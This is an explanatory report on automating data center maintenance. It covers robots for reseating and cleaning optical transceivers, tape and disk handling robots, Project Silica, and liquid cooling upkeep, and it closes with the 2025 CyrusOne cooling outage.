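A line card is a board of network ports that slides into a large switch. Microsoft's robotics program has since expanded its goals. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* lists fiber installation among the robots' tasks but gives no test results.

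Hong and colleagues call reseating surprisingly effective. It can improve the electrical contact, and it also restarts the electronics inside the transceiver. Cleaning takes more skill, especially with an MPO connector, because the technician has to inspect every fiber in it separately. Many shorter links have transceivers permanently attached to the cable, with no fiber ends to clean, so the next step after reseating is to replace parts.

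A repair can take days partly because technicians try one fix at a time, and each attempt needs a ticket that waits for a technician. After a reseat, the link goes back into use, and software issues a cleaning ticket only if the link fails again within a set period. A dirty link may work well enough at first and then drop in and out when the temperature changes. If each ticket takes a day, a link that needs a new transceiver takes three days to fix, one each for reseating, cleaning and replacement, even though the hands-on work may take less than an hour.

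### Repairs that disturb other links

A technician often has to move several cables to reach one transceiver. Moving them can interrupt the links they carry and sometimes causes a permanent fault. Hong and colleagues call these cascading failures. One repair can therefore lead to more tickets, which require technicians to move cables again.

The same risk discourages preventive work. Cleaning every connector on a switch might prevent some faults, but it would take many hours and could disturb links that work well. Hong and colleagues think robots could change this by doing the work when the network is quiet. For example, if several links on a switch had recovered after a reseat, a robot could reseat the switch's other transceivers before they caused trouble.

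Robots would still touch neighboring cables. Their advantage is that software can calculate in advance which cables a robot will move and shift traffic away from them until the robot has finished. In 2024 the Microsoft group had not yet connected its robots to the software that runs the company's cloud services.

OpenAI and Microsoft already protect their largest training jobs from many of these faults without robots. Araujo and colleagues describe a method that spreads each stream of data over more than a hundred paths. If a packet is lost, the network card stops using that path within a few tens of microseconds and sends the packet another way. The card uses the path again only after enough test packets get through. Separate software tests every link once per millisecond, so operators can tell which one needs repair.

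OpenAI used to switch off a flapping link until a technician had repaired and tested it. It now leaves the link on during the repair, and if the technician knocks a neighboring cable, traffic moves to other paths. Flapping links between switches have affected training so little that OpenAI gives their repair very low priority.

Faster repair is worth little on a link that the training job can do without, so a robot's value there would come mostly from the labor it saves. This weakens one argument for repair robots, because Hong and colleagues expect the main benefit to be repairs that take minutes instead of hours or days.

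Faults closer to the GPUs can still slow training. During a job on 50,000 GPUs, a transceiver on a first-layer switch flapped, briefly cutting one connection to each of four servers, three of which the job was using. Training slowed by about 25% for a minute and then recovered. A flap in a network card's transceiver is worse because it cuts all of the card's connections at once, and the method can't route around it. Araujo and colleagues report that such events are rare.

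### Microsoft's reseating robot

Microsoft's first prototype is a robot arm with a gripper narrow enough to slide between optical cables. The gripper moves the cables gently apart, then takes hold of the transceiver's pull tab. It presses only on the parts of the transceiver that the manufacturer intended people to handle, not on the cable or its plug.

*Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments Using 3D Scene Understanding*, by Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, explains how the robot reaches its target. Two cameras photograph each pull tab, and software uses five points on the tab to calculate its position and shape. The group trained this software on 10,000 computer-generated tabs because access restrictions make it hard to collect pictures inside real data centers. The robot can map the cables near its target within seconds from about six photographs, but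 mapping the whole switch takes a few minutes and requires photographs from more than 50 positions.

The software then plans the shortest route to a point just below the pull tab. Most robots plan their movements to avoid every obstacle, but here the cables leave too little room, so the robot has to push some aside. The planner allows it to push a cable sideways or down, but not up, because the cable would stay above the gripper and could get caught when the gripper closes. The gripper has to stop within a millimeter of the planned position, with only the target's own cable above it.

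The planner succeeded in 92.6% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The simulation supplied the exact position of every cable, so it tested the planning without the cameras. The complete robot then tried to reseat a transceiver in a randomly chosen port on a real switch. The group rearranged the cables before each of the 30 trials, and the robot succeeded in 25 of them (83.3%). With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%. Most failures happened at the edges of the switch, where ties pull the cables into a tight bundle. The robot generally did not harm the neighboring cables.

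These trials were easier than much of the work in a data center. The switch had a single row of cables with some gaps between them, while a full-size switch can hold 96 transceivers and a rack can hold many switches. The system also had trouble with black pull tabs in dark surroundings and could handle only upright tabs. If a robot with the same success rate tried to reseat a transceiver after each of the 32 daily flaps in the example, technicians would still have to deal with about five a day.

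The robot also worked at one switch and did not travel between racks. Hong and colleagues suggest building such robots into a rack or letting them move along a row, and they prefer small specialized robots to humanoids.

### Microsoft's cleaning machine

The second prototype cleans and inspects the connection between a transceiver and its cable. A technician or the reseating robot puts the transceiver into the machine with the cable still plugged in. Cameras identify the type and size of both parts, and a gripper separates them. Another mechanism turns the transceiver so that the tools can reach it. The machine inspects the parts, uses wet and dry methods to clean those that need it, and inspects them again. It then reconnects them in a way that leaves little chance for new dirt to get in.

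The machine can inspect the ends of eight fibers in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. The whole job takes a few minutes when the robot arm also unplugs the transceiver and puts it back. Microsoft's camera inspects the fiber without touching it, which avoids the damage that contact with technicians' usual tools can cause. It can also make detailed 3D scans that show chips in the glass.

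The variety of parts was one of the hardest problems. The gripper has to handle both LC and MPO connectors, and the ends of MPO connectors can be flat or cut at an 8-degree angle. The group also built the machine to inspect much steeper angles, in case future connectors need it.

If the machine can't verify that a part is clean, it alerts a person. The group wants the reseating robot to carry spare transceivers so that it can replace a faulty one and start the cleaning again. Hong and colleagues don't say how often the machine needs help, so its speed alone doesn't show how much labor it would save.

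*Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from the chip company Analog Devices for a similar job, in which a robot arm had to unplug a fiber connector, wipe the end on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. The tests compared six combinations of cameras and control software, with 48 trials of each. The best combination scored 76%.

That score is higher than the share of jobs the robot finished because it counts a successful grip and a successful reinsertion as one point each, out of 96. The published range of grip rates implies that the robot completed the full job in only 26 to 31 of the 48 trials, or 54% to 65%. Every time the robot gripped the connector, it also succeeded in wiping it, but the pad was a 3D-printed stand-in for a real cleaner, so the result is little evidence of whether the robot could get a dirty fiber clean enough to use.

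The test was also easy in other ways. The connector held a single fiber, and all the neighboring ports were empty because the two-fingered gripper couldn't work well among other connectors. The robot also stopped working after small visual changes, once when the researchers removed a red plastic block from the background and again when they changed how a cable ran along its arm. They fixed the first problem by cropping the camera images and the second by keeping the arm's cables in a fixed position. A real data center has far more visual variety, and its appearance changes whenever someone moves a cable.

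### Tests on denser equipment

Microsoft has since tried its robots on equipment from current AI systems. A video on *CRAFT*, the web page of its data center robotics team, shows a robot removing and replacing every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200, the generation before the GB300. The robot uses force sensors to find the socket and line up the plug, which helps because its gripper can block the view and a plug that is slightly out of line won't go in.

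The team reports a "high success rate" for inserting connectors but gives no percentage. The demonstration does show that a robot can work through all the connectors on a modern switch, not just reseat one transceiver. It is weaker evidence that a robot could do the same in a full rack in use, where cables from other equipment may hang in front of the ports. Meta's robots still cannot handle the dense cabling of GB300 racks.

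The team has a separate tool for crowded ports. *Chopstick-Inspired Non-Prehensile Manipulation for Datacenter Automation*, by Khurana, Hogg and colleagues, describes a system with two robot arms. One slides a chopstick-like tool between the cables and spreads them to clear space around the port, and the other inserts the transceiver. The first arm never grips a cable, so it doesn't have to separate one from the tangle, and it can work without force sensors or a plan for each cable.

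The team tested the tool in simulation and on real robot arms with randomly arranged cables, and the two arms together inserted a transceiver. The web page gives no success rate for this work either. The tool addresses the main weakness of the earlier reseating robot, which failed most often where the cables were closest together. A second arm takes up more aisle space, and the two arms have to avoid hitting each other.

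### Robotic patch panels

Some companies already sell robots that handle optical fibers, but they change connections and don't repair them. These robots work inside patch panels, which are cabinets where many fibers end in rows of sockets. Technicians change a network's layout by moving short cables from one socket to another. In a robotic patch panel, a robot inside the closed cabinet moves the cables when software sends a command. Hong and colleagues cite products from Eaton, Telescent and OptiClarity.

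The closed cabinet makes the job much easier to automate because the manufacturer decides where every fiber and socket goes, so the robot doesn't have to find its way through cables that someone else installed. Nokia Bell Labs has begun to work outside the cabinet, with a mobile robot that switches fibers and checks that the new path is correct.

After a failure, a robotic panel can connect a server through a spare fiber if one already runs to the right place. This doesn't repair the faulty link. The panel can't clean the far end of the cable or reach the transceiver, which sits in a server or switch elsewhere in the building. Someone eventually has to repair failed links, or the site will run out of spare fibers.

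Optical circuit switches can also route around faults by redirecting light between fibers. *OMRC* describes software that changes the connections in networks built with these switches after a failure and keeps 95.7% of training throughput. Technicians still have to make the repair, but as with a robotic patch panel, they have more time to do it.

### Making the parts easier to handle

Large data centers use tens of transceiver designs. Industry standards cover the end that goes into the socket, including the latch and electrical contacts. The back end, which technicians hold, can differ in shape, color, material and stiffness. People adapt to these differences easily, but a robot needs software that recognizes each kind of pull tab and a gripper that can hold all of them.

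Hong and colleagues propose redesigning the hardware to reduce this variety. A standard back end could have a color that stands out against the cables and a shape that doesn't bend out of position. It would be easier to see than the black tabs that Microsoft's cameras had trouble detecting, and it would let engineers build a simpler gripper. They leave the design to future research. Older transceivers would stay in use for years, so robots would have to handle both kinds or work only on newer equipment.

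Crowded cables caused most of the failures in Microsoft's trials, and a standard pull tab wouldn't solve that problem. Data center designers would also have to leave more space between cables or route them away from the ports. More space would probably mean fewer ports per rack, while AI operators are trying to fit more equipment into each rack.

Another approach is to build links that need fewer repairs. Converge Digest (2026) reported in July that Microsoft would deploy a new type of 3M connector in its Azure data centers. Ordinary connectors press the two fiber ends together, while 3M's widens the beam of light before it crosses between them, so a speck of dust blocks less of the light. The companies expect the connector to reduce routine cleaning and inspection, which would leave less work for technicians and cleaning robots.

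Microsoft is also developing cables that use tiny LEDs instead of lasers, which are sensitive to heat and dust. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft expects to commercialize MicroLED datacenter cables by late 2027*, researchers reported failure rates up to 100 times lower than those of conventional optical links. The cables reach up to 50 meters, so they could replace many links inside a server hall but not those between distant buildings.

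Other companies are moving the optical parts from the plug-in transceiver into the switch chip's package, a design known as co-packaged optics. Meta found that these links ran about five times longer between failures, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026). But a technician can't replace the optical parts separately. Spare channels can cover some faults, but once they run out, the technician may have to replace the whole switch, a much larger job than reseating a transceiver.

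## Handling tapes and disk drives

Robots have fetched data tapes for decades, while attempts to have them repair servers are much more recent. A large tape library can run for days without anyone touching a cartridge, though people still supply new tapes and repair the robots. Disk drives, like tapes, are fairly standard objects, but most of the robots that replace them are still in trials.

### Why operators still use tape and disk

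Tape is slow but very cheap. In 2021, a gigabyte of storage cost about 0.3 cents on tape, 2 cents on hard disk and 11.5 cents on flash, according to IBM data in Rosenthal's (2026) blog post *Microsoft's Project Silica*. A tape cartridge also uses no power while it sits in its slot. But a modern tape is more than a kilometer long, and winding it to the right place can take over a minute (Anderson, Aranas and colleagues, 2023, *Project Silica*).

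An AI company needs flash or disk for the data its accelerators are reading. Tape suits data it wants to keep but seldom opens, such as old training datasets and backup copies. *LTO Tape Shipments Up 57% in Q1 2026* (Fritts) lists AI training datasets among the main uses of tape. AI companies rarely publish how much of their data is on tape, so the best evidence comes from cloud archives, which hold many customers' data. In the Microsoft archive that Anderson and colleagues studied, users wrote 47 megabytes for every megabyte they read. *Project Silica* (Stefanovici, 2024) reports that backup, tape's original market, is now a small fraction of archive storage.

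Most tape follows the Linear Tape-Open (LTO) standard. Manufacturers shipped 160.3 exabytes (160.3 million terabytes) of LTO tape in 2025, 9% less than in 2024, but shipments in the first quarter of 2026 were 57% higher than a year earlier, according to StorageNewsletter's *LTO Capacity Shipments Grow 57% YoY in Q1 2026*. These totals assume customers compress their data. TechRadar's *Tape storage is not dead yet* puts the 2024 record of 176.5 exabytes at 70.6 without compression, and the same conversion gives about 64 for 2025. Disk makers shipped 1,418 exabytes in 2021, so tape is still a small market.

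### How a tape library fetches a file

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has one of the best-documented large tape archives. It had more than 1.4 exabytes on tape in June 2026, in seven libraries with 184 tape drives, according to Leduc (2026), in *CERN CTA Service*. Fetching a file from a library like these takes five steps:

1. Software looks up which cartridge holds the file and puts the request in a queue.
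2. A robot moves along rails to the cartridge's slot and pulls the cartridge out with a gripper. Some slots are several cartridges deep, so the robot may have to move others out of the way first.
3. The robot pushes the cartridge into a free drive, which winds the tape to the start of the file.
4. The drive reads the file and the system copies it to faster storage. CERN uses solid-state drives for this.
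5. The robot takes the cartridge out of the drive and returns it to a slot.

Each trip takes well under a minute. Torob, a shopping site, lists an average of 26 seconds to swap a cartridge in one of HPE's smaller libraries. The simulation in *TALICS$^3$* (2024) assumes a low-end robot makes 100 exchanges an hour, or one every 36 seconds. Better scheduling can speed up a robot without changing its hardware. HPSS Collaboration's *Library Efficiency* describes software that combines deliveries and returns so the robot always has a tape in its gripper when it moves. The software raised an IBM library from 78% to 99% of the manufacturer's rated speed.

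The drives usually take much longer than the robot. IBM lists LTO-10 cartridges at up to 40 terabytes and the drives at 400 megabytes per second, so filling a 40-terabyte cartridge takes about 28 hours. But in Microsoft's archive, 59% of reads were for files of about 4 megabytes or less. A drive can read a file that small in about a hundredth of a second once it has found it, so nearly all the time goes to moving and winding the tape.

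IBM's Diamondback library holds 1,548 cartridges, or 61.9 petabytes, in the space of one server rack. The largest version of Spectra Logic's TFinity library has 45 cabinets, two robots and room for 56,400 LTO cartridges, according to Spectra Logic's *Tape Storage Products*.

### How often the robots fail

Spectra Logic rates the TFinity at an average of 3 million cycles between failures. If a cycle is one cartridge move, a robot making 100 moves an hour without a break would run for about 3.4 years between failures, on average. An operator with 14 robots working at that rate would have a failure roughly every three months. Spectra Logic expects a repair to take 3 minutes if the technician can change the part while the library is running and 30 minutes if not.

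Anderson and colleagues are less positive, describing tape robots as prone to failures that make data unavailable. They were designing a competitor to tape, but they also had access to records from Microsoft's tape libraries. Their complaint is compatible with a high reliability rating, because one failure can have a large effect. Most libraries have one or two robots on fixed rails, and Black, Caballero and colleagues (2024) explain in *RASCAL* that two robots can't pass each other. If one stops, it can cut off a large part of the library.

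Operators buy extra tape libraries to guard against outages. CERN had seven in 2024, although it calculated that its 1.2 exabytes would fit comfortably in two. It also needed more speed and wanted to buy from more than one manufacturer (CERN, 2024).

### What people still do in a tape library

| Job | What the library does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove cartridges | Moves them between the loading station and the slots | Fill and empty the magazines at the station |
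| Clean the drives | Loads a cleaning cartridge and ejects it when it is used up | Put in a new cleaning cartridge |
| Replace a drive or robot part | Reports the fault | Take out the old part and fit a new one |
| Free a jammed cartridge | Reports the fault | Open the library and remove the cartridge |
| Move data to newer tapes | Copies the data from old cartridges to new ones | Load the new cartridges and take the old ones away |

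Loading cartridges takes little time. CERN wrote a record 62 petabytes in October 2025, enough to fill about 3,400 LTO-9 cartridges of 18 terabytes each. IBM's *Cartridge import and export performance* assumes that an operator needs less than 90 seconds to load or empty a ten-cartridge magazine. At that rate, one person could load that month's cartridges in under nine hours, not counting deliveries and unpacking. IBM can also ship the Diamondback with its cartridges already inside.

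Manufacturers have made repairs simpler too. IBM designed the Diamondback so that customers can replace most parts themselves, guided by online videos. Most replacements take two minutes or less, including replacement of the assembly that carries the robot's grippers, motors and bar code scanner. Customers can instead pay for an IBM engineer to come the same day or the next business day.

The biggest recurring job is moving data to new tapes. Anderson and colleagues estimate that a tape lasts about 10 years and a hard disk about 5. Newer cartridges also hold more, so replacing old ones frees slots. CERN's next migration will involve more than 400 petabytes and take about a year and a half, according to Leduc. Between July and October 2024, CERN copied over 35 petabytes from 2,000 tapes while continuing to record new data.

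At the 2024 average of 17.5 terabytes per tape, 400 petabytes would fill about 23,000 old cartridges. The data would fit on 8,000 new ones that hold 50 terabytes each. Handling all 31,000 cartridges at the speed in the loading example would take about 77 hours, or two working weeks for one person. The robots and drives would do the rest over 18 months. This estimate leaves out destroying old tapes and dealing with damaged ones.

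### Robots that replace failed disks

Disks have long been a common cause of repairs in ordinary data centers. Liu's *Disk Failure Prediction* cites a 2010 Microsoft Research study in which disks accounted for 78% of replacements and faults. At Alibaba, disks caused over half of hardware problems, according to BestHub, a site that republishes engineering articles. GPUs are a bigger problem in AI training clusters, but AI companies still need disks to store their data.

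A disk is one of the easiest server parts to replace. It usually slides into a bay at the front of the machine, and a technician can often change it while the server is running, which engineers call hot swapping. Robots have been slow to take over even this job:

- **Alibaba:** The company's Tianxun robot began by patrolling the aisles and inspecting equipment, with disk replacement planned as an upgrade, according to BestHub. Techrecipe's *Efforts to introduce data center robot technology* describes an Alibaba robot that finds a faulty disk and replaces it without human help. Techrecipe writes that Alibaba was introducing the robot, which doesn't establish how widely the company uses it.
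- **NTT:** A robot in the company's Frankfurt test lab removes a disk from a server and puts in another. Robotics and Automation News (2022) reports that NTT used it regularly in the lab and planned to develop it further with pilot customers.
- **IBM:** A patent by Fiebrich-Kandler, Krick and colleagues (2018), *Automated just a bunch of disks management*, describes a robot that collects a new drive from a store and exchanges it for a used one. The patent shows that IBM had the idea, but not that it built the machine.

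Google showed robots handling hard drives in its 2024 video, but again it is unclear how widely they are used. Swap times are much harder to find for disk robots than for tape robots.

Progress may be slow partly because a disk robot saves little labor. Storage systems keep extra copies of data on other disks, so a failed disk can usually wait until a technician has several to replace. If 20 disks failed at a site each day and each took five minutes to replace, one person could replace them all in less than two hours. The robot would also have to travel the aisles, recognize different servers and carry the right spare.

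### Machines that destroy old drives

Joe Kava, then Google's vice president for data centers, told Data Center Knowledge that robots had taken over the destruction of old drives in a "fully-automated disk-erase environment". Google had adapted the kind of industrial robots that car factories use. It wipes each drive and sells it if tests confirm that no data remains. Otherwise, a machine punches a steel piston through the drive and a shredder cuts it into small pieces.

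Technicians could keep up with the drives that failed from day to day. Google wanted robots mainly for large upgrades, when it might replace every two-terabyte drive with a ten-terabyte one and have a huge number of old drives to destroy at once. Robots also reduce the number of people who handle drives containing private data, which makes it easier for Google to track each drive until it is destroyed.

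Windows Central's *Microsoft leverages robotics and AI to disassemble and recycle defective hard disks* reports that Microsoft has used robots from Dobot Robotics to take defective disks apart and recover valuable components. In both companies' systems, the robot works on drives already removed from the server. Kava said at the time that robots lacked the dexterity to pull out a server and disconnect its cables, and that people still did the vast majority of daily operations.

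### Project Silica's climbing robots

Microsoft's Project Silica tried to fix the weaknesses of tape by replacing the tape and the robots. It stores data inside square glass plates about the size of a DVD. A laser writes the data as tiny marks in hundreds of layers, and a microscope with a camera reads them. Each plate holds up to 4.8 terabytes. According to Black (2026), in *Project Silica*, the data should last more than 10,000 years, so nobody would have to copy it to new plates every decade. The storage shelves have no moving parts and need no power or cooling.

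Small battery-powered robots carry the plates between the shelves and the machines that read them. Each robot weighs about 3.5 kilograms and hangs from two horizontal rails on the front of the shelves. It drives sideways at up to 2 meters per second. To change shelves, it lets go of one rail, swings its body around the other and grabs the next rail above or below. In tests by Anderson and colleagues, this took about three seconds.

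A tape robot depends on a fixed track, but a Silica robot can climb at any point along a shelf. If a Silica robot breaks down, the others go around it, and it blocks only the plates directly behind it and those on the shelves just above and below. The software normally gives each robot its own area, but any robot can reach any shelf, so another can take over the failed robot's area.

The system can also rebuild the data on blocked plates from other plates. It writes three extra plates for every 16 plates of data, and any 16 of the 19 are enough to recover the rest. It stores the 19 plates far enough apart that a single failure, even a collision between two robots, can block at most three of them, so the library can keep serving requests until someone comes to unclip the broken robot, which takes no tools.

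Anderson and colleagues simulated a library with 20 robots in which 10% of the plates were out of reach. The library easily met its target of returning data within 15 hours when it received an unusually large number of requests. When users asked for an unusually large amount of data, it took about 15 hours with readers running at 60 megabytes per second and 35 hours at half that speed. The main problem was the extra reading needed to reconstruct missing data.

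The project remained a prototype. The robots could not recharge themselves or change their own batteries, and the readers could not yet load plates fully automatically. Microsoft finished the research in 2025, and Black said in March 2026 that the laser was the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product. Rosenthal expects the robots to be much less troublesome than those in tape libraries, but he predicts that Silica will fail in the market. He argues that the archive market is too small to bring down the price of the lasers, and that customers already have tape systems that work.

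### Why storage came first

Tape was easier to automate than server repair because the cartridges are standard, the robot works in a closed space and it repeats the same movement. Engineers can decide in advance where every slot will be. This helps Silica's robot navigate without cameras, using radio tags on the rails and a sensor that measures how far it has driven. In tests by Black and colleagues, it stopped within half a millimeter of its target every time.

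The same Microsoft team later moved on to network repairs, where the transceivers have standard plugs but the loose cables around them get in the robot's way. Disk drives fall in between, because the movement is simple but server designs vary and the robot has to work in an aisle it shares with people.

Servers meet fewer of these conditions. According to an older Data Center Knowledge article on robot-run data centers, manufacturers don't design servers for robots to handle, and operators would need special cabling and redesigned racks. Scott Jackson, a robotics programmer at DevLinks, suggested that a robot could take a drive or a whole server to a central bay for replacement. The job in the aisle would then be more like fetching a tape. The robot would only need to swap one server for another, provided that the power, data and coolant connected automatically. A person or a more capable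 robot could then find and replace the broken part at a bench.

Some manufacturers now design equipment for easier handling, such as robotic patch panels and Nvidia's cable-free Vera Rubin trays. These designs do little for the servers and cables that operators have already installed.

Tape robots also have far more work to do. At 100 exchanges an hour, even a low-end one could make 2,400 a day, while the example site with 100,000 accelerators has about 25 accelerator failures a day. A server robot has fewer chances to pay for itself, and its jobs vary more.

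Even in tape libraries, where machines move the cartridges, people still repair the machines. IBM's two-minute replacements and Silica's clip-on robots let people make these repairs faster.

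## Keeping the cooling system working

A liquid-cooled AI rack can overheat within seconds of losing its cooling, so software and backup equipment have to respond before a technician could reach it. Workers do the maintenance that makes such failures rare and the repairs afterward.

### From the chip to the outdoor air

According to the heating and cooling engineering society ASHRAE (2025), heat from the chip first enters a cold plate, a metal heat exchanger with fins and channels inside. Liquid flowing through the channels carries the heat away. Cold plates usually sit only on the hottest parts, which give off about 70% to 80% of a server's heat (Davis and Bizo, 2023, *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*), and fans remove the rest.

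Hoses carry the warm liquid to the coolant distribution unit (CDU), where it flows past thin metal plates with the building's water on the other side. Heat passes through the metal, but the two liquids never mix.

The building's water loop can then release the heat outdoors in several ways. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing air over pipes. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) describes a dry-cooled system in which both loops are closed, so no water evaporates. A cooling tower cools better in hot weather by evaporating some of the water, which must then be replaced. A chiller has a compressor, like a refrigerator, and can make the water colder than the outside air.

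Liquid cooling also makes the division of work between facilities staff and server technicians less clear. With air cooling, facilities staff supply cold air and technicians maintain everything in the rack, but liquid cooling extends the building's plumbing into the server. Davis (2026), in *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance*, finds that at large sites facilities staff usually maintain the coolant distribution unit, while technicians maintain the tubing in the racks. The two teams still tend to negotiate the division for each project.

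### Coolant, filters and pumps

Most new systems use a mixture of 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, an antifreeze that also discourages bacteria. Purified water would carry heat better and be easier to pump, but it picks up contaminants and metal from the pipes and needs more monitoring. Davis explains that facilities staff already know how to maintain glycol mixtures from their work on building water loops. Operators accept slightly worse cooling partly because the glycol mixture is simpler to maintain.

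Workers still have to test the coolant, because impurities can clog the cold plates, but manufacturers differ on how often. Motivair recommends a test at startup and then once a year, or twice a year for dense AI racks. Lenovo lists continuous, monthly or quarterly monitoring, depending on the system. According to Vertiv, a maker of cooling and power equipment, a worker seals and labels a coolant sample and sends it to a laboratory, which checks the chemistry and the levels of corrosion inhibitors and biocides. An ASHRAE committee also recommends a laboratory test after workers fill a loop under vacuum, to confirm that the mixture is still uniform (StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 flags four ways direct-to-chip cooling loops go wrong*).

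Trane's *Installation, Operation, and Maintenance Coolant Distribution Unit* (2025) describes the routine work on a unit the size of a server cabinet. The unit can remove up to 1,350 kilowatts (kW) of heat, enough for about nine of Meta's 140 kW Blackwell racks.

| Interval | Examples of the work |
|---|---|
| Every three months | Look for leaks, check the filters, compare the temperature sensors with a calibrated one, tighten wiring, sample the coolant |
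| Every six months | Switch from one pump to the other, turn off a unit to see whether its backup copes, test the leak detectors |
| Every year | Check the drain valves for blockages, run the pumps and valves at full capacity, record the pumps' electrical current and running hours |
| After two years | Drain and replace the coolant if necessary |

Trane recommends service every three months in the first year and twice a year after that. The quarterly checklist has 23 items. About 10 of them, such as reading flow rates and downloading alarm logs, can be done remotely, but the rest require someone to inspect or handle the machine.

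Changing a filter takes 13 steps. The control screen shows which of the unit's two filters is more clogged. The technician locks the pump on that side so that it can't start, confirms that the other pump is running, closes two valves, and relieves the pressure through a drain hose. The technician loosens a clamp with a wrench, catches about four liters of coolant, pulls out the filter, and washes or replaces it. After tightening the clamp, the technician has to reopen the valves slowly to let trapped air escape. The racks keep running throughout, cooled by the other pump.

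To replace a pump, the technician also starts by isolating and draining one side of the unit. The job is heavier, but the second pump again handles the cooling load.

This work takes little labor. The example site with 100,000 accelerators needs about 194 MW for its racks, so it would have at least 144 of these units if liquid carried all the heat. Servicing each unit twice a year would mean 288 services. If each service took one person eight hours, the total would be about 2,300 hours a year, or the work of 1.3 full-time employees. Two people could still do it if the site had 50% more units as spares. The eight hours are an assumption, and the estimate leaves out breakdowns, leaks and outdoor equipment.

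### Finding leaks

Water that leaks inside a server can short-circuit the electronics immediately and may spill into the machines below. To repair the leak, technicians may have to shut down every computer on the same coolant loop. Davis and Bizo note that the risk of a leak grows with the number of tubing connections and with how often people do maintenance. Each repair that disconnects a hose therefore creates another chance for one.

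CDUs have drip trays with sensors that raise an alarm, and software may be able to give earlier warning. *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025) presents a proof of concept that predicts some leaks two hours ahead. Coolant pressure and humidity were the useful signals, while temperature hardly changed at first because the metal and air in a rack warm up slowly. Two hours would be long enough to move the computing work elsewhere and send a technician, who would still have to find the bad connection and fix it.

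Some designs make leaks less dangerous. One keeps the water below atmospheric pressure, so a small hole draws air in instead of letting water out. Another uses a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity, though it carries less heat than water.

### Towers, chillers and winter

Cooling towers need some of the dirtiest work on the site. Evaporating water leaves minerals behind, which build up as scale on the tower's surfaces. The warm, wet interior also suits bacteria such as *Legionella*, which can cause a deadly form of pneumonia in people who inhale the mist. Automatic controllers can add treatment chemicals, but workers refill the tanks, test the water and clean out the sediment. A closed system with dry coolers avoids most of this work.

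Boyd's *Recirculating chiller maintenance*, a guide to a smaller kind of chiller than data centers use, recommends a quick inspection every week. Its other tasks include cleaning the fins that release heat, cleaning or replacing filters, and lubricating pumps. How often each is needed depends on the site and on how many hours the chiller runs.

Before winter, workers have to protect the water in towers and outdoor pipes from freezing. They may drain equipment they don't need, change how the towers operate and check the antifreeze. Trane's procedure for checking antifreeze is to draw off at least half a liter of coolant, measure its concentration and top it up if it is too weak. In 2025, a mistake in this seasonal work disabled a whole data center in Illinois.

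### Why there is so little time

The time before a liquid-cooled rack gets too hot depends on how much heat its coolant can absorb:

t = m c ΔT / P

Here t is the time in seconds, m is the mass of the coolant in kilograms, and c is its heat capacity, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree Celsius. ΔT is the rise in temperature that the operator can allow, and P is the rack's power in kilowatts. With 50 kg of coolant at 4 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, a permitted rise of 10 degrees and a 120 kW rack:

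t = 50 × 4 × 10 / 120 ≈ 17 seconds

The heat capacity is realistic, since Trane's control screens show values of 4.0 and 4.18, the second for distilled water. The mass and the permitted temperature rise are assumptions. The table changes one number at a time. It uses the 140 kW that Meta reported for its Blackwell racks and the 200 kW that *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* (Schulz and Ye, 2026) says AI racks can exceed.

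| Case | Time for a 10-degree rise |
|---|---|
| Basic example, 120 kW | 17 seconds |
| 140 kW rack | 14 seconds |
| 200 kW rack | 10 seconds |
| 120 kW rack whose cold plates take 75% of the heat | 22 seconds |
| 120 kW rack with twice as much coolant | 33 seconds |

The formula assumes that the pumps keep running and spread the heat evenly through the coolant, as they would if the building's water loop failed. If the pumps stop, the small amount of liquid inside each cold plate has to absorb the heat alone. A powerful chip can then reach its temperature limit in under a second, according to Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*. Vertiv sells backup power for pumps, so it has reason to stress the danger, but Davis and Bizo also put the time for ordinary cold-plate systems at only seconds.

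ASHRAE cites less alarming tests on older liquid-cooled servers, which at full load began to slow down automatically about 30 seconds after the flow stopped. Those servers were rated at no more than 160 watts, while a tray in a modern AI rack uses several thousand. For air-cooled servers, ASHRAE puts the comparable time at 5 to 10 minutes.

When cooling fails, no technician could reach the rack in time to protect the chips in the first seconds. Moving the work to another machine may also take too long. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a 25 kg computing module using 5 kW would warm by 25 degrees in about a minute without cooling, and concludes that the hardware must cut its own power within a few seconds at most. The paper is about data centers in space, but the same physics applies on the ground.

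### What backup pumps and cold water add

ICT Today (2025) says that systems with cold plates store so little heat that they need a second pump that takes over automatically if the first fails. But a power failure stops both pumps, and cooling may not restart until the generators start, which can take up to a minute. Davis and Bizo reported in 2023 that most data centers had battery backup for their computers but not for their cooling. They suggest extending the backup to the pumps.

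The pumps don't need a large battery system. Vertiv says one rated at 90 to 120 kilovolt-amperes can support the CDUs for 4 MW of computers, so its rating is about 3% of the load it helps protect.

Stored cold water adds time if the chillers fail but the pumps keep running. By the same formula, cooling a 120 kW rack for one minute takes 180 kg of cold water, and 10 minutes takes 1,800 kg. For 100 MW of racks, 10 minutes would take about 1,500 metric tons, more than half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. A tank can therefore provide cooling while a chiller restarts, but it would have to be enormous to last through an overnight repair.

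Operators could also choose a design that heats up more slowly. Servers immersed in a tank of liquid can often run for tens of minutes after the cooling loses power, according to Davis and Bizo. But workers have to lift the machines out of the fluid to repair them, and most large AI sites use cold plates instead.

### The CyrusOne outage

On November 26, 2025, staff and contractors were preparing the cooling towers for freezing weather at a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois. The site houses the computers of CME Group, which runs one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CyrusOne later said the workers had not followed its standard procedure for draining the towers (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). They switched the towers to a cold-weather mode in violation of protocol, according to a confidential report on the incident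 (Carrier Management, 2025).

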